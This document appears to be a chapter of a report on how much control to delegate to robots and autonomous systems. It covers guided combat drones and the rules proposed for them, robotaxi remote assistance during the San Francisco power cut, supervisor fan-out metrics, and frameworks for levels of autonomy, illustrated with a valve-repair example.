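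Onboard guidance helps most close to the ground, where hills and buildings block the radio signal. Without it, Jajcay says, pilots pointed the drone at the target and hoped momentum would carry it there. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot recalls hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, a strike he says would have been impossible without onboard guidance. The guidance steered the drone to the object he had selected, but he had to judge whether it was a tank.

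CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The improvement is plausible because jamming brings down many drones, but its size is uncertain. CSIS describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, which matches only the smallest increase its own ranges allow (from 20 to 70 percent). Jajcay's team hit with 43 percent of its sorties without such guidance, and a rise from there to 70–80 percent would be less than a doubling. CSIS also notes that Ukrainian forces count a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The CSIS figures are estimates from people who make, buy or use the drones, rather than results from a trial that compared the same crews and targets with and without autonomous navigation.

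Ukraine began buying 10,000 guided drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. The newsletter Trench Art reports that guidance reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026, and that it largely solved the problem Jajcay described. That conclusion may be premature. The Australian Army Research Centre describes periods in which drones seemed decisive, followed by others in which jamming, obstacles and air defence reduced their effect.

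CSIS and Kostiuk and colleagues both say that people still make the decision to attack. How much control this gives them depends on how long before impact they decide. CSIS reports that target-recognition range has grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, 1 kilometre in 36 seconds and 2 kilometres in 72 seconds. If the pilot hands over control to the drone at the limit of that range and the link then fails, nobody can call off the attack during that time, even if an ambulance arrives, which could easily happen in 72 seconds.

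Jamming can make autonomy desirable for ground robots even when it isn't feasible. Kostiuk and colleagues call the need for a reliable link the central constraint on Ukraine's ground robots, but most of these robots still need a person to steer them at least part of the time. Training software to drive them is slow and expensive because shelling and wreckage keep changing the ground. Flying drones avoid this difficulty until the last few metres of flight.

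### The limits the ICRC proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, set out its position on autonomous weapons in 2021. It wants states to prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and weapons that select and attack people. For the rest, it proposes limits on:

- **Targets:** for example, only objects that are military by nature
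- **Duration, area and scale:** how long and how widely the weapon can operate, and how many attacks it can make
- **Situations:** for example, only places without civilians

It also wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

The ICRC is concerned that a person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports the ICRC's warning that this makes it hard to comply with the rules protecting civilians. The limits on area and duration address this problem. If civilians appear at a steady rate per square kilometre per hour, a weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for 10 hours will encounter 6,000 times as many civilians as one that searches 1 square kilometre for 10 minutes.

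The military objection to requiring supervision until impact is that the enemy could make the weapon fail by jamming its control link. A country that obeyed the rule could lose to one that did not. CSIS reports that Ukrainian officials want to replace soldiers in direct combat with machines because Russia has far more people, and it calls this goal an "existential necessity". Forbidding onboard guidance also does not always keep a human in control. A drone that loses contact with its pilot near the ground continues on momentum, and it is more likely to miss than one that can guide itself.

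This objection is strongest for software that finishes an attack on a target a person has selected. Such an attack is short, covers a small area and has a known target, so it could satisfy most of the ICRC's limits, although the person may be unable to stop it. The objection is weaker for a weapon that loses its link and then searches for its own target. The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons made a similar distinction. It barred certain uncrewed systems that lost contact from attacking targets an operator had not already selected.

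The proposed ban on targeting people is harder to reconcile with this war, in which FPV drones often chase individual soldiers. The laws of war protect soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and software would have to recognise both. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier who saw only drones until he surrendered. If drones automatically spared anyone with raised hands, attackers could raise their hands to get past them, which would be illegal but hard to prevent. A human operator could be deceived in the same way, but could at least consider what else the soldiers were doing.

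### The UN talks in late 2026

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block new rules.

The talks made some progress in 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, a group of government experts adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after settling elements of a possible agreement but not whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

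The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The members settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

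The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Existing humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons, but specific rules are unlikely before 2028. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that lessons about drones can go out of date within weeks, so rules tied to current technology may be outdated by the time they take effect. Limits on area and duration should last longer because they do not depend on how the software works.

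### People who block robots in the street

People who want to stop a civilian robot can usually do so without a jammer. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The cars stopped as a precaution and had no way to remove the cone. In September 2024, two men in the same city stood in front of a Waymo car and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car did not drive at them, so it stayed where it was with her inside.

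In both cases the software did roughly what its designers would have wanted after an accident. A safe state works when everyone nearby wants the robot to resume or doesn't mind it waiting, but someone who wants the robot to stop can exploit it. The cars could not simply be made more assertive, because a car that pushes through people deliberately blocking it will sooner or later push through someone who has fallen over.

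Remote staff can recognise that a cone on a driverless car's bonnet is a prank and not roadworks, reassure a passenger, call the police or suggest a way round. Human judgement is useful here because the difficulty is working out what other people intend. But remote staff cannot lift the cone, so a prank that takes a few seconds can require the company to send someone. Delivery robots have the same problem when somebody tips them over. A remote worker can speak to bystanders if the robot has a loudspeaker, but depends on one of them to set it upright.

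A company can also keep its robots out of places where people are likely to attack them. After protesters in Los Angeles burned several Waymo cars in June 2025, Waymo temporarily stopped serving the area. This protects the cars and any passengers, but it deprives residents of the service and gives anyone who wants the cars gone an incentive to attack them.

A robot can sometimes anticipate abuse by itself. Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, describe a robot in a Japanese shopping mall that children persistently blocked and sometimes kicked or punched. The researchers reduced the abuse by building a statistical model of when it happened and programming the robot to move away before it started, for example towards adults. The method suited children who were mostly bored and had parents nearby, and would probably work less well against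 an organised group that studied where the robot went.

Organised groups can also act on many robots at once. Riley Walz, who organised a prank in San Francisco in 2025, says about 50 people ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at the same time, and nobody got in. Waymo then suspended rides in the surrounding blocks until the next morning. The prank was harmless, but if a company sets its remote staffing by assuming that cars get into difficulty independently, a few dozen people with cones could produce more requests for help in one minute than the staff expect in an hour.

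## How many robots one person can supervise

The number of people a company must keep available to help its fleet of robots depends on how often a robot needs help and how long a person takes to solve each problem. A robot that gets stuck once a day and takes an hour to free uses more staff time than one that asks a two-second question every ten minutes.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, how long it works acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to acceptable work. These two times determine fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at once.

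Suppose an operator supervises robots that inspect pipes. Each works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. Once she has helped the first robot, she has nine minutes before it needs her again. In that time she can help nine others for a minute each, so she can supervise ten in total:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The ratio is the number of other robots, and the one added to it is the robot the supervisor started with. Each robot takes a tenth of her time, so ten robots take all of it.

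Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes would raise the fan-out to 19, and so would halving the interaction time to 30 seconds. A screen that shows the operator at a glance why a robot has stopped can therefore raise the fan-out as much as software that lets a robot work alone for twice as long.

The formula applies to identical robots. For mixed teams, *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) checks whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to help all the others. Suppose one robot needs 10 seconds of help after every 30 seconds of work, and another needs a minute of help after every 20 minutes. Together they take up about 30 percent of the operator's time, but the pair fails the test because the first robot runs out of instructions halfway through the minute the operator spends helping the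 second.

### What waiting does to the number

The ten inspection robots fit into the operator's day only if they need help one after another and she notices each one at once. Otherwise, some of them wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

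If each inspection robot waits 30 seconds before the operator starts to help, the fan-out falls from ten to seven. If it waits two minutes, the fan-out falls to four. The waiting time grows with the number of robots, so a designer has to measure or simulate it for the planned team size.

Robots wait mainly because the operator is busy with another robot or has not noticed that they need attention. The formula probably penalises the first kind of waiting too heavily, because the operator is doing useful work in the meantime. When she fails to notice a problem, the time is lost. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, not as a prediction.

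In one experiment, 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, but the supervisor had to change the plans when something unexpected happened and make sure the drones attacked the right targets on time. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 changes of plan and one with 13.

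The supervisors used one of four versions of the planning software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table, and the second showed it as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and suggested how to avoid them. The most automated version armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself unless the supervisor objected within 30 seconds.

Delays averaged 264 seconds when a supervisor had not noticed a problem, and 35 seconds when a problem had to wait while the supervisor handled others. Some supervisors forgot to attack a target and left a drone circling, while others let one fly into a threat area. When Cummings and Mitchell included both kinds of delay, their estimates of how many drones one person could supervise fell by 36 to 67 percent, with the smallest drop for the most automated version.

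Unexpectedly, people using the version that suggested improvements became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. When many plans changed, they could not effectively control even their four drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four versions is uncertain. The finding that failing to notice problems accounted for most of the waiting is more secure, because it held in both the quieter and the busier sessions.

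Even without a queue, a supervisor should not be busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were working more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, the operator of the inspection robots should supervise at most seven.

### How the surroundings change the number

Crandall and colleagues wanted to measure neglect time and interaction time with a single robot, so that a designer could estimate the fan-out before building a whole team. They compared three ways of driving a simulated robot through a maze:

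- **Joystick:** the person steered and the robot avoided obstacles. The researchers called this teleoperation, although it is a form of shared control.
- **Next junction:** the person told the robot what to do when it reached the next junction, such as turn left.
- **Waypoints:** the person marked a series of points on a map and the robot made its own way to them.

Forty students with no experience of driving the robots took part. They could work with a robot for as long as they liked, but when they finished, the software locked them out for a set time. The lockout lasted 10 seconds for the joystick, 5 to 30 seconds for junction commands and 10 to 60 seconds for waypoints. During it, the students drove a second robot or did two-digit sums, so they came back thinking about something else, as a real supervisor would.

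The computer continuously scored each robot by how quickly it was approaching its goal, as a share of its top speed. The researchers used these scores to draw one curve showing how performance fell while a robot was left alone and another showing how it recovered when the person returned. Once a designer sets a minimum acceptable score, the first curve gives the neglect time, which is how long performance takes to fall to that minimum, and the second gives the interaction time. A higher minimum shortens the neglect time, so the fan-out depends partly on how well the robots have to work.

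In a moderately complex maze, a robot following waypoints was still working at about 40 percent of its capacity after 30 seconds alone, while a robot controlled by joystick or junction commands was at or close to zero. The joystick brought a robot back to full performance soonest, but people had to give it almost constant attention to keep its average score at 30 percent. The joystick's fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, was therefore close to one. Junction commands also required much more attention than waypoints.

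Crandall and colleagues measured the complexity of a maze by its junctions and clutter, because they expected both to affect how long a person could leave a robot alone. A robot with instructions for one junction can travel a long way down an empty corridor, but in a maze full of junctions it soon needs another command. The person may also need longer to work out where the robot is and where it should go next.

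In a further experiment, the researchers measured junction commands again, along with a more automated method in which the robot planned its own route through an area the person chose. They used the results from 13 people to predict how long others would take to find nine goals with three robots, then had 24 other people do the task in mazes at three levels of complexity.

In complex mazes where at least two of the robots relied on junction commands, the model predicted that a person would do as well with two robots as with three. The robots were the same as in the simple mazes, so a fan-out measured there would have been wrong for the complex ones. A manufacturer that advertises how many robots one person can supervise should therefore say where the robots were working and what they were doing.

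People supervising robots in those complex mazes did better than predicted. They parked the robots in different areas and waited for a goal to appear near one of them. This worked because any robot could collect any goal. The formula treats each robot's work as separate, so it does not account for this strategy. In the other conditions, the predictions were close to the measured times, and the model ranked the teams in almost the right order.

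The researchers also tested a real robot in a condemned building cluttered with boxes. Eight people operated it, playing Tetris between turns. Waypoints again let people neglect the robot for longer, but the robot performed better with junction commands while someone was attending to it. The robot did not know its exact position, so a waypoint on the map did not always match the right place in the building. Choosing between the two methods would mean deciding whether to get more work from each robot or to supervise more of them.

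### What 70 people for 3,000 cars can tell us

Waymo reported in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 by October. The same number of agents would each have covered 57 to 64 vehicles, but Waymo may well have hired more.

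The February ratio limits how much help the cars could have received. Seventy people can give each vehicle in the fleet an average of at most 84 seconds of attention per hour. A car on the road could receive more when others were parked, but 70 people could not have been driving thousands of cars by remote control. Human Progress concludes from the ratio that the software was handling the vast majority of situations by itself, which seems right if it means the vast majority of driving time.

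The ratio is much less informative about how often cars asked for help, because that also depends on how long each answer took and how much of the time the agents were busy. Waymo has not published figures for either. Its cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. The following table shows how often cars would have asked for help under four sets of assumptions.

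| Length of an answer | Share of time agents are busy | Requests per hour, whole fleet | Average distance between a car's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 10% | 840 | 28 miles |
| 10 s | 10% | 2,520 | 9 miles |
| 30 s | 70% | 5,880 | 4 miles |
| 10 s | 70% | 17,640 | 1.3 miles |

The highest rate is 21 times the lowest, although the numbers of agents and cars are the same throughout. Only the companies can narrow this range, and all seven that Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to refused to disclose how often their cars needed help, according to his office.

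Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that advice reaches a car within "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves its question without that advice. In the same letter to Markey, which The Verge quotes, Waymo says a car may ask even when it could confidently proceed. The number of requests would therefore overstate how often the cars needed help. A better measure would be how often and how long cars stood still waiting for an answer.

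In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, people struggled to supervise four drones. Helping a drone took 82 seconds on average, from selecting it to sending the solution, while Waymo says its agents' interactions typically last seconds. The drones' supervisors also had to spot many of the problems themselves. Waymo's cars request help automatically, which removes the largest source of waiting in the experiment as long as the car detects that it needs help. A car can also often stop and wait for help, which a drone heading for an air-defence missile cannot do.

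Regulators can also set the ratio without measuring how much attention each robot needs. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three robotaxis, partly out of concern for traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs. They have since loosened the requirement. At that ratio, each car could have 20 minutes of an operator's attention per hour, but the rule is not evidence that cars needed that much.

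### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait until an agent answers.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) says it had detected some signal failures by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or return them to their depots.

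Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the regulator defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of them, the car then drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Waymo at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

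The count includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so it does not show how many cars were waiting for an agent. Waymo also says it cannot always tell whether a stopped car needed the help it received. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, more than four for every stop in the filing. The software could evidently handle a dark signal most of the time, but the cases it could not handle came close together, and there were too few agents to deal with them.

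SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says in its account of a March 2026 city hearing that at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted each stop as a separate car. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with the filing.

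The city's emergency managers also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Their director, Mary Ellen Carroll, said the trouble with the cars began almost immediately, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's account of a quiet afternoon. The accounts may differ because Waymo based its own on the requests it was handling, not on conditions in the streets.

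### Independent and simultaneous requests

A comfortable staffing level can fail quickly. Suppose, for example, that seven agents cover 300 cars, which is close to Waymo's ratio. Each car sends one request an hour on average, and each answer takes about 30 seconds. The fan-out is then 120 cars per agent, so in theory the seven agents could support 840 cars. With 300, they are busy only 36 percent of the time.

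If the requests are independent, they arrive at random and rarely coincide. Erlang's formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, then gives the chance that every agent is busy when a request arrives. The first two rows of the table use this formula. The third row assumes that 200 cars reach dark signals at the same moment. The fourth assumes that those cars keep reaching dark signals and each send another request after every five minutes of driving.

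| Situation | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with her own 43 cars, independent requests | 36% | 17 seconds |
| Seven agents sharing 300 cars, independent requests | Under 2% | 0.1 seconds |
| Seven agents, 200 requests at once | 193 of 200 | 6.9 minutes |
| Seven agents, 200 cars asking after every 5 minutes of driving | Nearly all | 8.8 minutes |

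Sharing the cars among the agents almost eliminates waiting in normal conditions, because when one agent is busy another is usually free. It helps little when the requests arrive at once. The seven agents need 29 rounds of 30 seconds to answer the 200 simultaneous requests, so the last car gets its answer after 14.5 minutes, and 179 of the cars wait two minutes or more.

The fourth row is closer to a real power cut, in which cars keep reaching new junctions. Seven agents can answer 14 requests a minute, so each of the 200 cars gets an answer about every 14.3 minutes. Each car drives for five of those minutes and waits for nearly all the rest. At any time, about 130 cars are standing still.

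Someone could have predicted the overload by using the right neglect time in the fan-out formula. With five minutes of driving between requests, the fan-out is 11 cars per agent, so seven agents can support 77 cars instead of 840. Only the streets have changed, not the cars or the agents. But a company that calculates staffing from an average day will not have a neglect time for a day like this, and if such days are rare, they will hardly change the average.

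Actual queues can also be worse than calculated. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require freeing particular cars first. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may tell a car to go while another robotaxi is still blocking it. To avoid this, she would need to see the whole junction as well as each request.

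### Preparing for a surge

The company in the example could employ more people, but it would need 50 agents instead of seven to answer all 200 simultaneous requests within two minutes. On an ordinary day, those agents would be busy 5 percent of the time, and long quiet periods make people slow to notice trouble. The old Chinese ratio would provide 100 agents for the 300 cars, enough to answer everyone within a minute, but few taxi services could afford it.

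A company could instead call in extra staff when requests start to rise. This works if the staff arrive before the queue gets long. In San Francisco, the service was suspended less than an hour after requests surged, so the extra staff would have needed to be on call and already trained.

Reducing the number of requests can achieve the same result more cheaply. If only one in ten of the 200 cars requested confirmation, the seven agents could answer all 20 within 90 seconds. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked during smaller power cuts. A check that delays a small fleet by a few seconds can bring a large fleet to a stop, so a company has to reconsider such rules as its fleet grows.

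Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The example partly supports this distinction, because every car in it does what its designers intended. But the designers also decide when a car should ask for help, so they share responsibility for the number of requests the agents receive. Missy Cummings, co-author of the drone experiment, said the power cut showed that remote assistance needs regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A limit on how long cars may wait during a surge would address the problem more directly than a fixed number of cars per person, because a company could meet it with better software, more staff or a smaller fleet.

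Waymo told the regulator that it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also now mark a whole region as having a power cut, so that cars there need to request help less often. Cars that request help for the same reason can often use the same answer, so one person who confirms that the power is out can prevent hundreds of separate requests. But a mistake would affect all of those cars, whereas the agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin misdirected only one.

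## Setting the degree of delegation when the properties conflict

Giving every car the same answer in a power cut saves time but makes a mistake more harmful. The properties also conflict in the valve room, where an unreliable link is a reason to leave more to the robot, but a hand-wheel that might shear off is a reason to leave less. Three published frameworks are meant to help designers with such choices.

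### Three frameworks

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer sets the automation of each function separately, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. In the valve room, the cameras could sweep the walls automatically and software could outline possible leaks. The operator would choose the valve, and the robot would turn it. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels mostly describe the choice of action, so this model extends their idea to the other three functions.

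The designer then asks how each setting would affect the people involved, for example their workload and their awareness of the situation. Parasuraman and colleagues treat these effects as the primary criteria, and the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action as secondary. That order suits a control room better than work on a valve that might break, where the consequences of an error could rule out a setting before anyone considers the operator's workload.

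The model has some experimental support. Onnasch and colleagues found that harm from failed automation was most likely to appear at one of the model's boundaries, between analysing information and choosing an action. But the nuclear plant simulator trials did not find that trade-off. In a published reply to the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

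*Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) proposes that designers start instead by asking what the task is, how much a failure would matter (the task's criticality) and what the environment is like. Designers then ask which parts of sensing, planning and acting the robot could do. After that, they choose one of ten levels, from manual work to full autonomy, and consider the effects on trust, workload and acceptance.

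This order fits physical tasks better, since criticality is close to error hazard and the environment largely determines predictability. However, the paper bases the framework on a review of earlier research and does not test it in an experiment. It also leaves the designer to decide what to do when the environment favours autonomy but the criticality does not.

The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), from the US standards institute NIST, scores a robot on the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its environment and its independence from people. It includes complexity because independence alone is a poor measure of autonomy. For example, a washing machine needs no help during a cycle, but most people wouldn't call it highly autonomous.

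Each score combines several measurements. One measure of independence is the share of mission time during which people intervene. For the environment, NIST proposes a "solution ratio", the number of choices open to the robot divided by the number that would work. In an open field every direction works, so the ratio is 1. If an arm can reach for the hand-wheel in 200 ways but only 8 avoid the pipes, the ratio is 25. If none work, the ratio is infinite. The ratio does not measure how hard the right choice is to carry out. A railway and a tunnel through rubble both score 1, so the framework adds a separate rating for clearance.

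For conflicts between properties, the most useful part of ALFUS is its exception to averaging. ALFUS normally averages its measurements, but NIST recommends using the lower score when one weak ability limits the whole task. For example, a robot that perceives poorly cannot carry out a complex manoeuvre however well it plans. The same applies to delegation. If turning a wheel scores 9 out of 10 for predictability, 9 for having a safe state and 1 for how easily people can repair a mistake, the degree of delegation should be based on the 1, not the average of 6.3.

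ALFUS is supported by agreement among the practitioners who developed it in 17 workshops between 2003 and 2007. Other standards bodies adopted some of its vocabulary. But ALFUS left several scales undefined, and it hypothesized that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the robot can do. It also described a single overall index as probably over-simplified.

### What levels leave out

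Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object to levels more fundamentally in *Coactive Design* (2014). A level assigns work to the person or the machine as if each could do its part alone, but each often depends on what the other is doing.

Suppose two robots both outline the most likely hand-wheel and let the operator choose another, which puts them at the same level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The first robot shows her only the outline. The second also shows which features it matched and how its arm would approach, and lets her drag the outline into place. If the outline is slightly wrong, she can quickly correct it with the second robot, but with the first she has to reject it and start again.

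Johnson and colleagues therefore ask designers to check, for each part of the work, whether the partners can observe each other's state, predict each other's actions and direct each other. The US Defense Science Board had already recommended in 2012 that the Pentagon stop relying on levels of autonomy. The ALFUS workshops ran into a related problem when they could not agree whether a mission's complexity depends on how much of it a person does, because people and robots may break the same job into different steps.

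The objection is a convincing reason not to specify a robot by its level. A supplier who promises level 6 promises that the operator may stop the arm, but not that she will be able to tell when to stop it. Levels are still a convenient way to record who had the authority to decide, which matters after an accident.

### The valve, phase by phase

Suppose an earthquake has damaged a plant and a pipe is leaking slowly in a contaminated room. Everyone has left the building. One operator has one robot, and the debris on its route is not moving. The link between them has a round-trip delay of one second, but it fails at random about once a minute, for up to 30 seconds.

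| Phase | Control mode | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the route, the force limit and the response to a lost link | The person decides before the robot enters | She has the most time now |
| Driving to the room | Supervisory control, with waypoints | The robot can stop safely and reverse out of a wrong turn |
| Inspecting the leak | Supervisory control of the cameras, with the person interpreting the pictures | Taking pictures does no harm, but the damage is unfamiliar |
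| Choosing the valve | Remote assistance: the robot proposes and the person decides | Closing the wrong valve could do serious harm, and the robot can wait |
| Gripping the wheel | Supervisory control, after the person approves a preview | Steering would need a steadier link |
| Turning the wheel | Supervisory control, a quarter-turn at a time | Force builds up too fast for a person, and the stem could shear |
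| Checking the result | The person, using new pictures and flow readings | A wheel that stops turning may be closed or jammed |
| Driving out | Supervisory control, retracing the route | The robot has just driven it |

An operator might most want to do the gripping phase by hand. In the earlier example, gripping took eight moves and 20 seconds without delay, so a one-second delay on each move extends it to 28 seconds. If the link fails once a minute on average, she has a 63 percent chance of finishing without an interruption. Sending a preview and an approval instead takes about two seconds of link time, which raises the chance of avoiding an interruption to 97 percent. The robot also needs to stop when commands stop arriving. If it kept moving at its last commanded speed of 5 centimetres per second, the gripper would travel 1.5 metres during a 30-second failure.

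The properties conflict most when the robot turns the wheel, because contact is a reason to leave control to the computer while irreversibility is a reason to give it to the operator. Dividing the decisions by how quickly they must be made works better than choosing a halfway level of delegation, which would suit neither property. The robot keeps the force below the limit, which requires reacting within milliseconds. After each quarter-turn it stops, eases off and reports the resistance. The operator can then take a minute to decide whether to continue, raise the limit or give up.

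As in bomb disposal, the robot has to respond differently to a lost link once its gripper has made contact. If the link drops after that, the robot should finish or abandon the quarter-turn, reduce the force and stay where it is.

### Changing one property at a time

These assignments hold only for this plant. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Phase affected | New assignment |
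|---|---|---|
| The valve is exactly where the drawings show it, and the team has rehearsed on a copy | Gripping | The robot runs a tested program, and the operator only monitors it |
| Loose rubble covers the route, and the software cannot judge what will bear the robot's weight | Driving | Teleoperation in short moves, with a wait after each |
| The robot has a reliable cable | Gripping | Shared control: the operator steers and the robot aligns the wrist |
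| The pipe may burst within a minute | Choosing the valve | The robot closes the likeliest valve on a list approved beforehand |
| The valve has a light lever that cannot break | Turning | Supervisory control without pauses |
| Closing the wrong valve would cut off a reactor's cooling | Choosing the valve | A second person checks the choice against control-room readings |
| Someone has swapped the labels and may be jamming the link | Choosing the valve | The operator traces the pipes on the plant's drawings and ignores the labels |
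| The operator has six robots | Inspecting | Software sorts the pictures and shows her the doubtful ones |

The cable changes who guides the gripper, but the robot still limits the force because an operator reacts too slowly to do so, even over a perfect link. The delegation of driving out stays the same in nearly every row because the task is predictable, slow and easy to interrupt. The row with six robots has the weakest justification. Fan-out is a reason to give the operator fewer pictures, but it doesn't make the software better at recognising unfamiliar damage, so the plant may be wiser to find another operator.

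When two properties change together, the inequality from the section on hazard can help. Suppose the robot picks the wrong valve once in 20 times, the operator picks it once in 200, and a wrong choice adds two hours of leaking. Asking the operator then prevents an average of (0.05 − 0.005) × 7,200 = 324 seconds of leaking. If an answer takes 40 seconds, the robot should ask. If the link has failed and will take ten minutes to repair, the robot should go ahead alone.

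Now suppose that closing the wrong valve does as much harm as 100 hours of leaking. Asking is then worth a wait of up to four and a half hours, so the robot should wait through the same ten-minute failure. The poor link favours delegation in both cases, but the larger loss outweighs it in the second. The error rates are invented, but the calculation shows that it is worth finding out how often the robot picks the wrong valve, which people can measure with photographs before they send it in.

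### Letting the operator switch

So far the modes follow a plan made in advance. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) tested whether operators could choose modes well during the task. People drove a simulated robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back. In teleoperation they used a joystick. In the autonomous mode, which this report calls supervisory control, they clicked on a destination and the robot drove there. In the third mode they could switch between the two with a button.

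The experiment impaired both the robot and the operator. In one part of the maze, noise added to the robot's laser scanner made the robot worse at locating itself and avoiding obstacles. In another part, operators saw ten cards, each showing two objects, and had to say whether the objects were the same shape seen from different angles. They had to prioritize the cards over driving. Every operator had first completed a training course in each mode without a collision. Each of the 24 operators used all three modes, and 23 produced usable data.

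| | Teleoperation | Autonomous driving | Operator switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 429.6 s | 483.9 s | 413.6 s |
| Average collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Time plus 10 s per collision | 453.9 s | 490 s | 419.2 s |
| Workload score | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

When operators could switch between driving by joystick and letting the robot drive itself, they were only 16 seconds faster than with the joystick alone, but they had about a quarter as many collisions. They let the robot drive while they studied the cards and took over when its scanner became unreliable. With the joystick alone, most collisions happened when people tried to drive and study the cards at once.

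The ranking of the other two modes depends on the time penalty for each collision. Teleoperation ranks above autonomous driving with the ten-second penalty, but below it once the penalty exceeds about 30 seconds. A collision could easily delay the robot longer than that in a contaminated building where nobody can go in to free it. Switching ranks first at any penalty because it had both the shortest time and the fewest collisions.

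People also rated switching as harder work than autonomous driving, and many described it as more stressful but more fun. They took about 40 seconds per set of cards in every mode, compared with 33 seconds when they had no robot to look after. Even a robot that was driving itself or standing still seems to have taken some of their attention.

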